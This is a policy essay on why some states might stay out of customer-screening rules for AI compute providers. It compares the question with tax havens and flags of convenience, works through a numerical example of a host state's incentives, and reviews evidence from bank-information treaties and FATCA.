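# Why states might stay out of customer-screening rules for AI computing to attract data-centre investment

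## Customer screening for computing providers, and the worry about states that stay out

Customer screening requires a company to identify its customers, keep records of them, and report or refuse some of them. Banks have worked under such rules, known as know-your-customer (KYC), for decades. Since 2023, some researchers and governments have wanted to extend them to companies that rent out compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, drew up an early and detailed plan for the United States. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, then described a wider role for these companies as a checkpoint between AI developers and the state. Building one of the most capable AI models requires many specialised chips at once. Few developers can afford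 to own them, so the companies that rent them out are well placed to notice who is building what.

Customers can use chips located in another country. If a state introduces screening, some customers may therefore take their business to a state that has not, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Tax havens attracted money this way, and flags of convenience (registration in a state with which the shipowner has little connection, usually for lower cost or lighter rules) attracted ships. The worry is that some states will decline to join a screening regime, meaning a set of screening rules that several states share or that one state imposes on others, and will use their lax oversight to win data-centre investment. A handful of willing states could run an effective regime among themselves if only minor business can move. But if the largest projects can move too, the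 states that screen would lose investment and see little more of what customers are doing than they did before.

### Renting chips in another country

An AI data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. It differs from an ordinary data centre mainly in having many AI accelerators, which are chips that perform simple calculations in parallel, and in how fast those chips exchange data. Many developers use these chips through the cloud, a market of about $600 billion that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025).

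A customer abroad can use a provider's chips remotely. It opens an account or, for a large order, negotiates with the provider's sales staff. Then it picks the type and number of chips, sends its code and data over the network, and pays by the hour. For years, American export controls did not cover this remote access, because they governed only the shipment of chips. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 comment in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Shenzhen University, a Chinese institution with government links that used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud when Chinese entities could not buy them directly. The case became public only after Reuters journalists searched through Chinese procurement documents.

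Remote access also has advantages for regulators. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment and knows how much computing power each customer is using, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

What the customer does with the chips also matters. Training, in which a model learns from a large dataset, can take tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months for the most capable models. According to Heim and colleagues in 2024, those chips had to be in one place. Running a trained model to handle users' requests, called inference, can also take vast compute in total, but it consists of many separate jobs that a company can spread over many sites. A state without a cluster large enough to train the most capable current models may still be a good place to run one. Egan and Heim designed their plan around training and left inference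 for later work.

### What a screening duty contains

Most customers would never notice the scheme that Egan and Heim propose, because it starts only at a threshold. The provider already counts chip-hours for its bills, and can convert them into an estimate of total arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of projects in 2023. The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access.

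The provider first checks the customer's identity. A corporate customer supplies its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number or equivalent, and the names of its directors and senior managers, and the provider compares these with official registries. The provider then has to find the beneficial owners, the people who really control the customer, because a shell company with valid papers can act for anyone. Egan and Heim borrow the American definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership. For each of these people, the provider needs a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. If the customer sublets the chips, the provider may have to look into the subletting too.

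The customer also states in general terms what it wants the compute for. Throughout the contract, the provider checks whether usage matches that purpose, using billing and hardware data without reading the customer's code. It might notice, for example, that a customer who promised to run a model appears to be training one. Egan and Heim concede that a declared purpose can be difficult to verify. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the personal information that providers now collect, but they consider billing data very hard or impossible to falsify. A provider would therefore be much more certain of how much compute a customer had used than of who the customer was.

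Next, the provider keeps records of both sales and refusals. It reports to the government any customer that fits a high-risk profile, such as one that is on a sanctions or export-control list, has unclear funding, or asks for far more compute than the current leading models needed. Finally, it refuses or cuts off the customers whom the law forbids it to serve.

A developer could avoid screening by splitting a large job among several providers and staying under the threshold at each, much as people break up bank deposits to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues think this would be very difficult for the most capable models. If the next generation needs ten times the compute of the present one, and the threshold sits just above the present one, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few providers have that much compute to rent out. This reasoning is sound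 if every provider screens, but a developer that can use a single large provider in a state outside the regime does not need to split the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accordingly notes that a refused customer can spread its work across jurisdictions as well as providers.

### From proposal to export rule

Parts of the idea reached American policy quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Heim and colleagues equate with about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. The Department of Commerce proposed rules in early 2024. But according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers in the spring of 2026, although both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed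 one. By then the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. In July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress.

The United States then introduced something close to a screening duty through export controls. In November 2026 it began to require an export licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

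Researchers have outlined international screening schemes. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), governments or an international body would require large providers to verify their users, log their usage and deny compute above a threshold to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the records. No broad international regime of this kind exists yet, so evidence on how states would behave has to come from older analogies, such as bank secrecy and ship registration, and from export rules that now require similar checks.

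### What staying out can mean

People who worry about states staying out can mean different kinds of conduct. A state may simply not sign, for reasons that may have nothing to do with investment. When the comment period on the American rules closed in 2024, an analysis in the legal outlet Lawfare predicted that both allies and adversaries would have concerns about privacy, dependence on America's biggest technology firms and the reach of American law. Heim and colleagues add that many countries, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, are exploring computing capacity of their own and so may be less interested in common rules. A government with such motives might still police its data centres strictly under domestic law.

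Signing without enforcing is harder to detect, because on paper the state looks like any other member. It need not be deliberate. In *AI regulation* (2025), an article on how states and companies behave strategically over AI rules, and in their summary of it, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that often some companies comply and others evade, because the government lacks the technical capacity or the political will to close the gaps. They also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the European Union's data protection law. In the United States, according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Counting signatures would miss such failures, which is presumably why the Financial Action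 Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lists jurisdictions by whether their safeguards work in practice.

Heim and colleagues suggest that states sceptical of AI risk might promote lighter regulation to attract investment, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate tax. Such a state would be a compute haven, one that draws in data centres or their customers by screening less than others do. A state can also become a haven without advertising lax rules, because displaced demand, the business that leaves states with screening, may move to a quiet non-signatory or a careless member if the chips are there. A government that wants privacy guarantees or lacks inspectors might join properly once it has them, but one that uses lax rules to attract business would join only if it expected to lose more from those rules than it gained.

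### Why some expect havens

Concern about states that stay out has been part of the screening proposal from the start. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, it could drive away customers who place a high value on privacy, including both honest customers and those a regulator would want to see. Heim and colleagues argue that unilateral action also gives providers and customers a reason to move to places with lighter rules, so the screening states lose market share and can no longer see the risky projects that leave. Large providers already have data centres in many countries, which might make the move easier. Heim and colleagues also do not expect the banking precedent to apply fully, because most governments want to stop organised crime and the financing of terrorism but agree much less about the dangers of AI.

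Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI companies to copy offshore finance by spreading a business over several legal systems so that no single one can control it. In his example, a firm that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election works through a Bermuda holding company, which licenses an algorithm from Ireland, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He also argues that if shipowners can escape regulation with objects as large and easy to track as ships, virtual assets must be even harder to constrain.

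The example is weaker than it looks as an argument about customer screening. Generating election propaganda takes little compute compared with frontier training, so the firm would have stayed below a threshold like the one Egan and Heim propose. Nussbaum grants that the most effective systems of 2023 were large and expensive and belonged to firms with much to lose. His forecast depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper, and on less scrupulous organisations getting hold of them.

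Lancieri and colleagues argue that regulatory arbitrage (choosing a jurisdiction for its rules) follows from ordinary competition between governments, which want AI entrepreneurs and investment and know that companies compare their terms. Their main example of a state signalling light regulation to attract AI business is the United States, after President Trump's order of January 2025 rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures. This example fits poorly with the usual picture of a regulatory haven as a small island. It also shows that a state can be lax about some AI rules and strict about others, since the same administration later tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

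### Why others doubt it

Several of the people who raise this worry also give reasons to doubt it. Egan and Heim thought American dominance of cloud computing would make even a purely domestic scheme matter worldwide. They cited a very uncertain estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough power for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of these centres. A government also cannot create what large data centres need by relaxing a rule. Heim and colleagues stress that few companies can supply compute on the scale that the most capable models require, and that their facilities need land, cooling, connectivity and a great deal of power.

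The doubters' other main argument is that the United States and its allies control the manufacture of the most advanced chips. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach" in which only states that adopt the oversight scheme may import them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the participation of every state that hosts large-scale compute as an open problem, and suggests that governments use export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative states. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a distinction by Hawkins and colleagues between three levels of control over compute: the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that runs it, and the nationality of the firm that supplies its chips. The host state controls only the territory. If an American company runs the site on American chips, the United States may be able to impose screening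 there even if the host state has not agreed to it.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the club approach could seriously harm the American semiconductor industry, and that it works only as long as the United States and its partners keep their lead in chips. The argument from concentration is strongest for training and applies much less to running models, which does not need a single enormous site. Heim and colleagues had no estimate of how much business would move in response to a given screening burden, and called for research on it.

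## What a host state gains and loses by staying out

Without an estimate of how much business it would lose by joining a screening regime, a government can still compare the two options in general terms. A host state that stays out keeps all its customers and may attract others who want to avoid checks. However, it risks being cut off by the states that control exports of advanced AI chips, at present mainly the United States. A host state that joins loses some customers and has to pay for inspectors, but its supply of chips is safer.

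### What hosting is worth

Northern Virginia has about 200 data centres, more than anywhere else in the world, so it gives an idea of the most a host can gain. According to the World Bank's *Compute* (2025), the industry in Virginia provided nearly 15,000 direct jobs in 2018, or more than 45,000 counting indirect effects. The direct jobs brought $1.9 billion in pay and benefits, and the industry generated about $600 million in state and local tax. These figures come from a regional technology association, which has an interest in making the industry look valuable. A country with three or four sites would get only a small part of this, and fewer of the indirect jobs if it had to import equipment and specialists.

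Announcements of data-centre investment usually give the total cost of a project, but much of that money leaves the country at once. A leading Nvidia chip costs between $30,000 and $40,000, so a site with 50,000 of them would spend $1.5 billion to $2 billion on chips alone. Few host states make such chips, so the national accounts record the purchase as both investment and an import. The two entries cancel out, and the chips add nothing to the host's output in the year they arrive. Later, customers pay rent to the operator, which is often foreign and has to buy new chips every few years. The host keeps the construction wages, a small permanent workforce, the income from land and electricity, and whatever tax it has not waived to attract the project.

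Even land and electricity sales have drawbacks. If the grid has no spare power, a data centre takes electricity from other users. The World Bank warns that tax exemptions for data centres can affect electricity prices and crowd out industries that employ more people. In Frankfurt, data centres pushed up the price of commercial space, and in 2022 the city restricted them to certain areas. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore all paused new construction for a time to relieve their grids. These governments turned away investment, presumably because one more data centre was worth little to them by then. A more favourable example is the Chinese province of Guizhou, which had 37 large data centres running or under construction by early 2023. The World Bank credits them with driving the province's digital economy. But China had chosen Guizhou as its pilot area for big data, so its experience may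 be a poor guide for a small state that competes for foreign operators.

A government may also want chips within its borders so that local companies and researchers can use them. Users close to a data centre get faster responses, and sensitive data can stay in the country. But the chips belong to the operator, which can rent all of them to foreigners unless the host has negotiated a share. Local companies can also rent compute abroad, as companies in most countries already do. American providers account for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud exports. Domestic access matters most to a government that fears losing access to foreign providers or does not want to depend on them.

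### What joining costs

By staying out, a host state keeps customers who would fail the checks, and some honest customers who value their privacy or dislike paperwork. It also avoids administrative work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes licensing any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres would have to account for every chip they bought, protect their customers' models from theft, report customers who train the most capable models, and refuse compute to unlicensed AI companies. A state that joined would need officials who can tell whether operators comply.

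The third drawback of signing is friction with other powers. If the regime bars many Chinese companies as customers, China may treat the host's signature as a hostile act, and the host could lose trade unrelated to data centres.

### A worked example

This example is illustrative. Its numbers are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, and they do not describe any real country.

- V is the yearly value of hosting to the state, after subtracting its own costs.
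- a is the share of customers, by value, that the state loses if it introduces screening.
- k is the yearly cost of running the screening.
- q is the chance that supplier states cut off a state that stays out.
- E is the yearly value of the displaced demand that moves to this state.

Staying out pays if

(1 − q)(V + E) > (1 − a)V − k

The left side is what the state can expect to earn outside the regime. This is the sum of its existing business and any displaced demand, multiplied by the chance that it keeps its chips. The right side is what remains of its existing business inside the regime, minus the cost of screening. The formula assumes that a state earns nothing once it loses its chip supply, and that members never lose theirs.

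Suppose screening drives away a fifth of customers (a = 0.2) and costs 2% of the value of hosting (k = 0.02V). The right side is then 0.8V − 0.02V, or 0.78V. If no other state has joined, there is no displaced demand, so the left side is (1 − q)V. Staying out is better for the state only if 1 − q is more than 0.78, which means the chance of a cut-off, q, must be below 22%.

Now suppose that nine similar states have joined, and that each has lost customers worth 0.2V to the one state still outside. E is then 9 × 0.2V = 1.8V, and the left side becomes (1 − q) × 2.8V. The outsider has far more to gain, so it will accept a much greater risk. Dividing 0.78 by 2.8 gives about 0.28, so staying out pays as long as the chance of a cut-off is below about 72%.

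The state could serve all these customers only if it had enough power and buildings. If a power shortage limits the extra business to 0.3V, the left side is (1 − q) × 1.3V, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 40%. The table adds two intermediate cases, in which all the states still outside the rules, including the one deciding, share the displaced demand equally.

| Other states that have joined, out of nine | Displaced demand per outsider | Staying out pays if q is below | The same, if power limits E to 0.3V |
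|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2V | 35% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.8V | 57% | 40% |
| 9 | 1.8V | 72% | 40% |

Without the power limit, the last few states are the hardest to recruit. Doubling the administrative cost, k, raises the first figure only from 22% to 24%. Lost trade matters more, since that figure rises to 32% if joining also costs the state a tenth of V in trade with China.

The assumption about cut-offs matters most. If a supplier refuses to sell new chips, those already installed keep running and may earn money for several more years. If a cut-off destroys only half the value of hosting, the first figure doubles to 44%, and a lone outsider with E = 1.8V gains by staying out even if it is certain to lose its supply. Two other simplifications make staying out look better than it is. First, if the last outsider joined, customers who merely dislike paperwork would have nowhere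 to go, so it might lose far fewer than a fifth of its customers. If it lost none, the 72% would fall to 65%. Second, a state that took in the unwanted customers of nine others would be conspicuous, so q would probably rise along with E.

### What the theory of tax competition adds

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades. In the standard model of tax competition, two countries tax capital that can move between them, and each can cut its rate to attract capital from the other. Genschel, Lierse and Seelkopf explain in *Dictators Don't Compete* why the smaller country has more to gain. Suppose a small state has 10 units of capital, a large one has 990, and both tax them at 30%. If the small state halves its rate, it loses 1.5 units of revenue. It can recover that by attracting 10 more units of capital, about 1% of what its neighbour has. The large state would need another 990 units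 to recover the revenue lost from the same cut, and only 10 exist elsewhere.

Displaced demand could favour small states even more. If the lone outsider in the worked example were a tenth the size of each of its nine neighbours, their lost customers would be worth 18 times its own V. Staying out would then be worthwhile unless the chance of a cut-off were above about 96%. But the state would need room for 18 times its existing business. If power again limits growth to 0.3V, the threshold returns to 40% and being small is no longer an advantage.

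In the standard model, the small country benefits largely through wages. Incoming capital gives each worker more equipment, so employers want more workers and pay them better. This makes sense for factories but much less for data centres, which need few permanent staff. Genschel and colleagues also argue that democracies respond more to tax competition than autocracies do, because most voters live on wages while autocrats depend on a small elite. They tested this on the corporate taxes of 99 countries between 1999 and 2011. The same may not hold for data centres, because an autocratic government whose elite owns the land and the power company might want them even if ordinary workers gain little.

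*The theory of international tax competition and coordination*, by Keen and Konrad, distinguishes the movement of productive capital from the shifting of paper profits. Both have parallels in AI computing. A data centre is productive capital, slow to build and costly to move. A customer who switches to a data centre abroad is more like a company shifting its paper profits, since nothing physical has to move. The customer can switch quickly, but only if the other country has spare chips.

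Slemrod and Wilson (2009) modelled tax havens that attract profits on paper. They call these havens parasitic because they earn income by helping taxpayers in other countries avoid tax, and because both the havens and the governments that fight them use up real resources. In their model, the other countries gain even if only some of the havens close. A compute haven would be parasitic in this sense if it attracted customers mainly by not screening them, but the word fits less well if it offers cheap power and merely happens not to screen.

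Elsayyad and Konrad (2010), in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, came to a different conclusion by considering how havens compete. In their model, a high-tax country faces two havens that charge investors a fee for secrecy, and it can pay either of them to close. Suppose there are 100 units of capital, of which 70 always stay at home, 10 will use only the larger haven, 5 will use only the smaller one, and 15 go wherever the fee is lower. Suppose also that the highest possible fee is 1 per unit. While both havens are open, they undercut each other to win the 15 mobile units, and the larger haven's expected profit is 10 and the smaller one's is 8. If the larger haven closes, the smaller one can charge the full fee on its own 5 units and the 15 mobile ones, so its profit rises from 8 to 20.

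The high-tax country must pay 10 to close the first haven and 20 to close the second. It could close both for 18 by making a joint offer that pays out only if both accept, because a haven that refuses then gets no more than its old profit. As long as the country needs enough revenue to keep its tax rate high, it never gains by closing just one haven, and closing them one after the other costs more than it is worth. Elsayyad and Konrad acknowledge that international organisations may be unable to make a joint offer, and find that starting with the larger havens is then cheaper.

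The remaining compute haven would benefit in much the same way, which somewhat weakens the argument from scarce power. A power shortage limits how many customers the haven can take, but not how much they are willing to pay. Customers with something to hide may pay well above the normal price if they have nowhere else to go, so E could be worth more than the 0.3V that its volume suggests. However, the data-centre operator would collect the extra money, and the host state would receive only the share it managed to tax.

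Several other assumptions about tax havens do not hold for data centres. A tax haven can take in more money without building much, but a compute haven with no idle chips has to build before it can serve another customer. Unlike a tax haven, it also depends on its opponents for supplies, because it has to keep buying their chips. The state would have to attract investors years before it knew how many customers other states would lose, and those investors would know that a change in export rules could leave them with an empty building.

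A small state can also attract business by being well run. In *Tax havens or safe havens*, Pieretti, Thisse and Zanaj (2011) modelled a small and a large country that compete for investors through both taxes and the quality of their institutions. If capital moves easily and the small country is better at building sound institutions, it builds them and can charge a higher tax than the large country. It relies on low taxes alone when it has no such advantage. Companies that rent compute may likewise pay for reliable courts and a secure supply of chips. If joining attracted as many customers as it drove away, *a* would be zero, and staying out in the first case would be worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off were below 2%.

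The effect of common rules on a small host state also depends on their design. In *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, a two-country model by Kanbur and Keen, the smaller country loses if both have to adopt the same tax rate, anywhere between their existing ones. But both gain from a minimum rate in that range, since the larger country can respond by raising its own rate and the smaller one keeps the lower rate. By analogy, small host states might accept a minimum screening standard but reject identical rules for all.

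### Reasons for staying out that have nothing to do with lax rules

Some governments would hesitate to join even if they lost no customers by it. A government that wants both American chips and Chinese trade may see joining as taking sides. Chinese cloud companies have been catching up with American ones, especially in East Asia and the Pacific, so a state there may host both. It might be willing to stop criminals from renting chips but unwilling to refuse a Chinese company for being on an American list.

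Sovereignty is another concern. The World Bank points out that a country that relies on foreign data centres already exposes its citizens' data to foreign law. Reporting on customers to an outside body could expose more data. To keep control of important government data, Estonia has stored backups on its own machines in Luxembourg since 2017, under an agreement that gives the site the same rights as an embassy. If similar arrangements became common for AI chips, it would be unclear which government should check who uses them.

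Many governments also lack the people to do the work. The World Bank describes a shortage of data-centre and cloud specialists in developing countries, made worse by qualified people leaving for richer ones. The regulator would have to compete with the data centres for the few who stay. In such a country, the small k in the worked example is misleading, because even a government with the money would need some years to get competent inspectors.

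Governments may distrust rules written by others. High-income countries have 77% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres (which rent space to many companies), and low-income countries have less than 0.1%. A government with almost no compute could reasonably suspect that the rules would protect those who already have it. Trager and colleagues expect less advanced states to be wary of being left out of decisions about a technology that affects everyone.

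### Excluding outsiders from trade

Trager and colleagues propose trade restrictions on states that stay out. A new International AI Organization would certify states, not companies, after checking that they had adopted common standards and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states. The proposal is partly modelled on civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines. If American regulators find that a country does not meet the agency's standards, they can ban all its airlines from flying to the United States.

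Governments often fail to punish those who break an agreement, because each would rather leave that to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make restricting trade with outsiders a condition of certification. A member that kept trading freely with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would go ahead unless members acted together to prevent it.

In the worked example, this adds a loss of trade, T, to what an outsider risks. The left side becomes (1 − q)(V + E) − qT, where q is now the chance of losing both chips and trade. If T equals V, the lone outsider with E = 1.8V stays out only if q is below about 53%, compared with 72% before. If T is five times V, the threshold falls to about 26%. For a country whose other exports are worth far more than its data centres, the threat could be decisive.

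Under the proposal, the organisation could also help a state that lacks inspectors by monitoring companies on its behalf, while the state kept the power to punish them. Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, other countries donated courses, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the problem. Such help would not win over a state that wanted to be a haven, but it might be all that a willing government with few specialists needed.

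Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This gives the plan some support, although governments may sign such treaties mainly when they already want the result.

The import ban looks harder to enforce than the limits on chips. An airport can refuse a plane, but a machine part looks the same whether or not its designer used an AI model from an uncertified state. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A haven could also serve customers who sell only at home or to other states outside the rules, whom the ban would hardly affect.

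Rivalry among the great powers is another difficulty. The permanent members of the UN Security Council had broadly similar interests in aviation and nuclear power, but they are rivals in AI, and some might use inspections to learn what another country's companies can do. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave the inspection of companies to each state's own regulator. This protects secrets, but the certifying body then has to rely partly on what a government reports about its own industry. They also acknowledge that if a few key markets left the stricter version of the agreement, which includes compulsory trade restrictions, others might follow until little of it remained.

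Joining might not guarantee a state's supply of chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for exports but not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. If a member still had a 10% chance of losing its supply, the first limit in the worked example would rise from 22% to 30%.

Another proposal is for a small group of states to start the regime and add others later. This is easier than waiting for everyone, but it resembles the one-by-one approach that Elsayyad and Konrad found so costly. Each new member increases both the business that outsiders can pick up and the market that they may lose, so the appeal of staying out depends largely on which grows faster. Alternatively, a treaty could take effect only once most of the important host states have signed, which would come closer to the joint offer. Some shipping conventions have used similar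 thresholds.

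## Tax havens and the exchange of bank information

From 2009, governments signed treaties with individual tax havens to exchange bank information, and from 2014 they brought most havens into a single scheme of automatic reporting. Banks recorded foreigners' deposits throughout, so economists could measure how much money moved and where it went.

Bank secrecy matters because tax offices need someone other than the saver to report savings. French banks report their customers' interest income to the French authorities, so French residents can hardly hide it. Swiss banks used to send no such reports, so France had to rely on what residents with Swiss accounts chose to declare. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, cite an estimate that havens held about 8% of the world's household financial wealth in 2008, or roughly $6 trillion.

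### Twelve treaties each

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had been asking tax havens since the late 1990s to sign treaties on exchanging bank information. Most declined. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the OECD named 42 havens that did not comply, saying each needed at least 12 treaties. The G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against any that refused. Within five days every haven had promised to sign 12, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300.

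A haven could stop at 12 treaties and leave most of the world uncovered. Johannesen and Zucman counted 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories, so full coverage would have taken around 11,000 treaties. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and these did not help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

The treaties also provided information only on request. A tax office had to name a particular taxpayer and give good grounds for suspicion, and could not ask for a list of all its residents with accounts. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties. In 2008 a single Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

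One case shows how a client might respond to such an agreement. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

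### Where the deposits went

To see whether others did the same, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from financial centres around the world. For every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, they could see how much the residents of each country had deposited in each of 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. They then compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not, using this equation:

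log(deposits) = α + β × signed + pair effect + quarter effect + error

"Signed" is 1 when the country and the haven have a treaty and 0 otherwise. The pair effect controls for permanent features of the two places, such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect controls for events that affected every pair, such as the financial crisis. The coefficient β measures how much deposits changed after a treaty, compared with pairs that had none. It was −0.1156, which corresponds to a fall of about 11%.

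Johannesen and Zucman called this effect "quite modest" in their 2012 working paper and in the published article. The effect on tax evaders was probably larger, because the deposits include money belonging to multinational companies, which had no reason to react. If evaders own about half of the total, as the available evidence suggests, they withdrew about 22% of their deposits. Most of their money still stayed where it was. Johannesen and Zucman attributed this mainly to a low perceived risk of detection in the working paper, but presented that as one of several possible explanations in the published article.

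The money that moved seems to have gone mostly to other havens. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by an average of 1.2% in each haven that still had no treaty with it, but did not rise in havens that already had one. Together, these small increases roughly equal the fall in the haven that signed. Suppose French residents have $100 million in havens, including $10 million in a haven that now signs a treaty with France. An 11% fall takes $1.1 million out of that haven. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that a treaty covering a tenth of a country's haven deposits raises deposits in each of the other havens by about 1.2%, which on the remaining $90 million is also about $1.1 million. The match is only approximate because the two percentages come from different versions of the equation.

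Total deposits in the havens with available data stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but money moved to the havens that had cooperated least. Cyprus signed only two treaties that met the OECD standard, and its deposits grew by 60% between late 2008, when its figures begin, and the first half of 2011. Guernsey signed 19, and its deposits fell by 15%.

Johannesen and Zucman tested whether something other than the treaties could explain these results. Deposits that banks hold with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change when countries signed. Havens also had not tended to sign with countries whose deposits were already falling. But the evidence for relocation is weaker than the evidence for the 11% fall. When they also allowed for separate yearly changes in each haven and each saver's country, they still found the fall but could no longer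 detect the relocation.

People might also have left their money in a haven but started to declare it. Switzerland publishes figures on this, because European savers there could avoid a withholding tax by reporting their interest at home. In 2011 French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned in Switzerland. The declared share had risen since 2006, but no faster for countries that had signed a treaty than for others.

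In a later study, *Tax evasion in new disguise?*, Menkhoff and Miethe (2019) examined 1,397 pairs of countries using data up to the end of 2017. They found a larger initial effect, with treaties reducing haven deposits by 27.5%. But the effect faded over time, and treaties signed after 2010 had none. They suggest that evaders had found new ways to disguise their money.

The rule that havens must sign at least 12 treaties gave them a reason to sign as few as they could. Johannesen and Zucman therefore recommended a single agreement covering every country, much as Elsayyad and Konrad's model of competing havens would suggest.

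### Why havens tend to be well governed

If havens gain so much business, it is surprising that more small states do not become havens. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) compares the roughly 15% of countries that are havens with the rest. The havens were small and rich, as expected, and they also scored well on a World Bank governance index that covers areas such as political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption. For an otherwise typical country or territory with under a million people, the estimated chance of being a haven rises from 26% to 61% as governance improves from Brazil's level to Portugal's.

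Dharmapala and Hines argue that investors need to trust a haven. A government can promise low taxes and then raise them, seize the investment, or run the economy so badly that nobody makes a profit. Investors who expect this will stay away whatever the tax rate. American investment in 2005 fits their explanation. Among the better-governed half of 55 countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower went with about 6% more investment by American companies. Among the other half, tax rates made no detectable difference. A badly run state would therefore gain little by cutting its taxes.

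This result has several limitations. It compares countries at one point in time, so becoming a haven could in principle have improved a country's governance. Dharmapala and Hines reply that bureaucratic efficiency in the early 1980s also predicts which countries are havens, though they had this data for only a few havens. The figures of 26% and 61% come from a sample of 56 small countries and territories, in which the relationship is only borderline significant. They also concern tax havens for companies. *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens* (Dharmapala, 2023) stresses that multinationals mostly use havens legally and openly, so they need low taxes much more than secrecy.

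Havens that attract people with something to hide may be the better comparison for customer screening. Dharmapala and Hines mention a study by Slemrod that found no link between good governance and appearing on an international list of money-laundering countries. A state might therefore need a much better reputation to attract a data-centre investor than to attract a customer who rents chips for a few weeks.

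Later research has also examined when countries become havens. Laffitte, whose work Dharmapala reviews, identified 148 legal reforms in 48 jurisdictions during the twentieth century that introduced features such as bank secrecy or companies with few disclosure duties. Jurisdictions were more likely to pass such laws after gaining independence from a colonial power, and after other countries in their region raised taxes. Income per head then grew in the jurisdictions that passed them. This suggests that states respond to demand from abroad, so a state with no interest in being a compute haven today might become interested after its neighbours introduce screening.

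Other researchers object to dividing the world into havens and other countries. *The Financial Secrecy Index* (Cobham, Janský and Meinzer, 2015) scored jurisdictions for secrecy and adjusted for how much financial business each one handles. Some large economies then looked far more important than the usual picture of small islands would suggest. The index's weights are open to argument, and two of its three creators worked for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens. But a moderately secretive country with an enormous financial sector, of which the United States is the main example, can plainly hide more money than a very secretive island with a few banks.

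### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

The United States was the first to move from requests to automatic reporting on a large scale. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which makes foreign banks and other financial institutions report the accounts of American taxpayers. An institution that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States. Since almost every large bank has American investments or clients who do, few could afford to refuse, even if their own government opposed the law. American control over advanced chips offers similar leverage over data centres.

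Most governments then made agreements with the United States so that their banks could comply without breaking local privacy law. By 2022, 113 countries had such agreements, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris.

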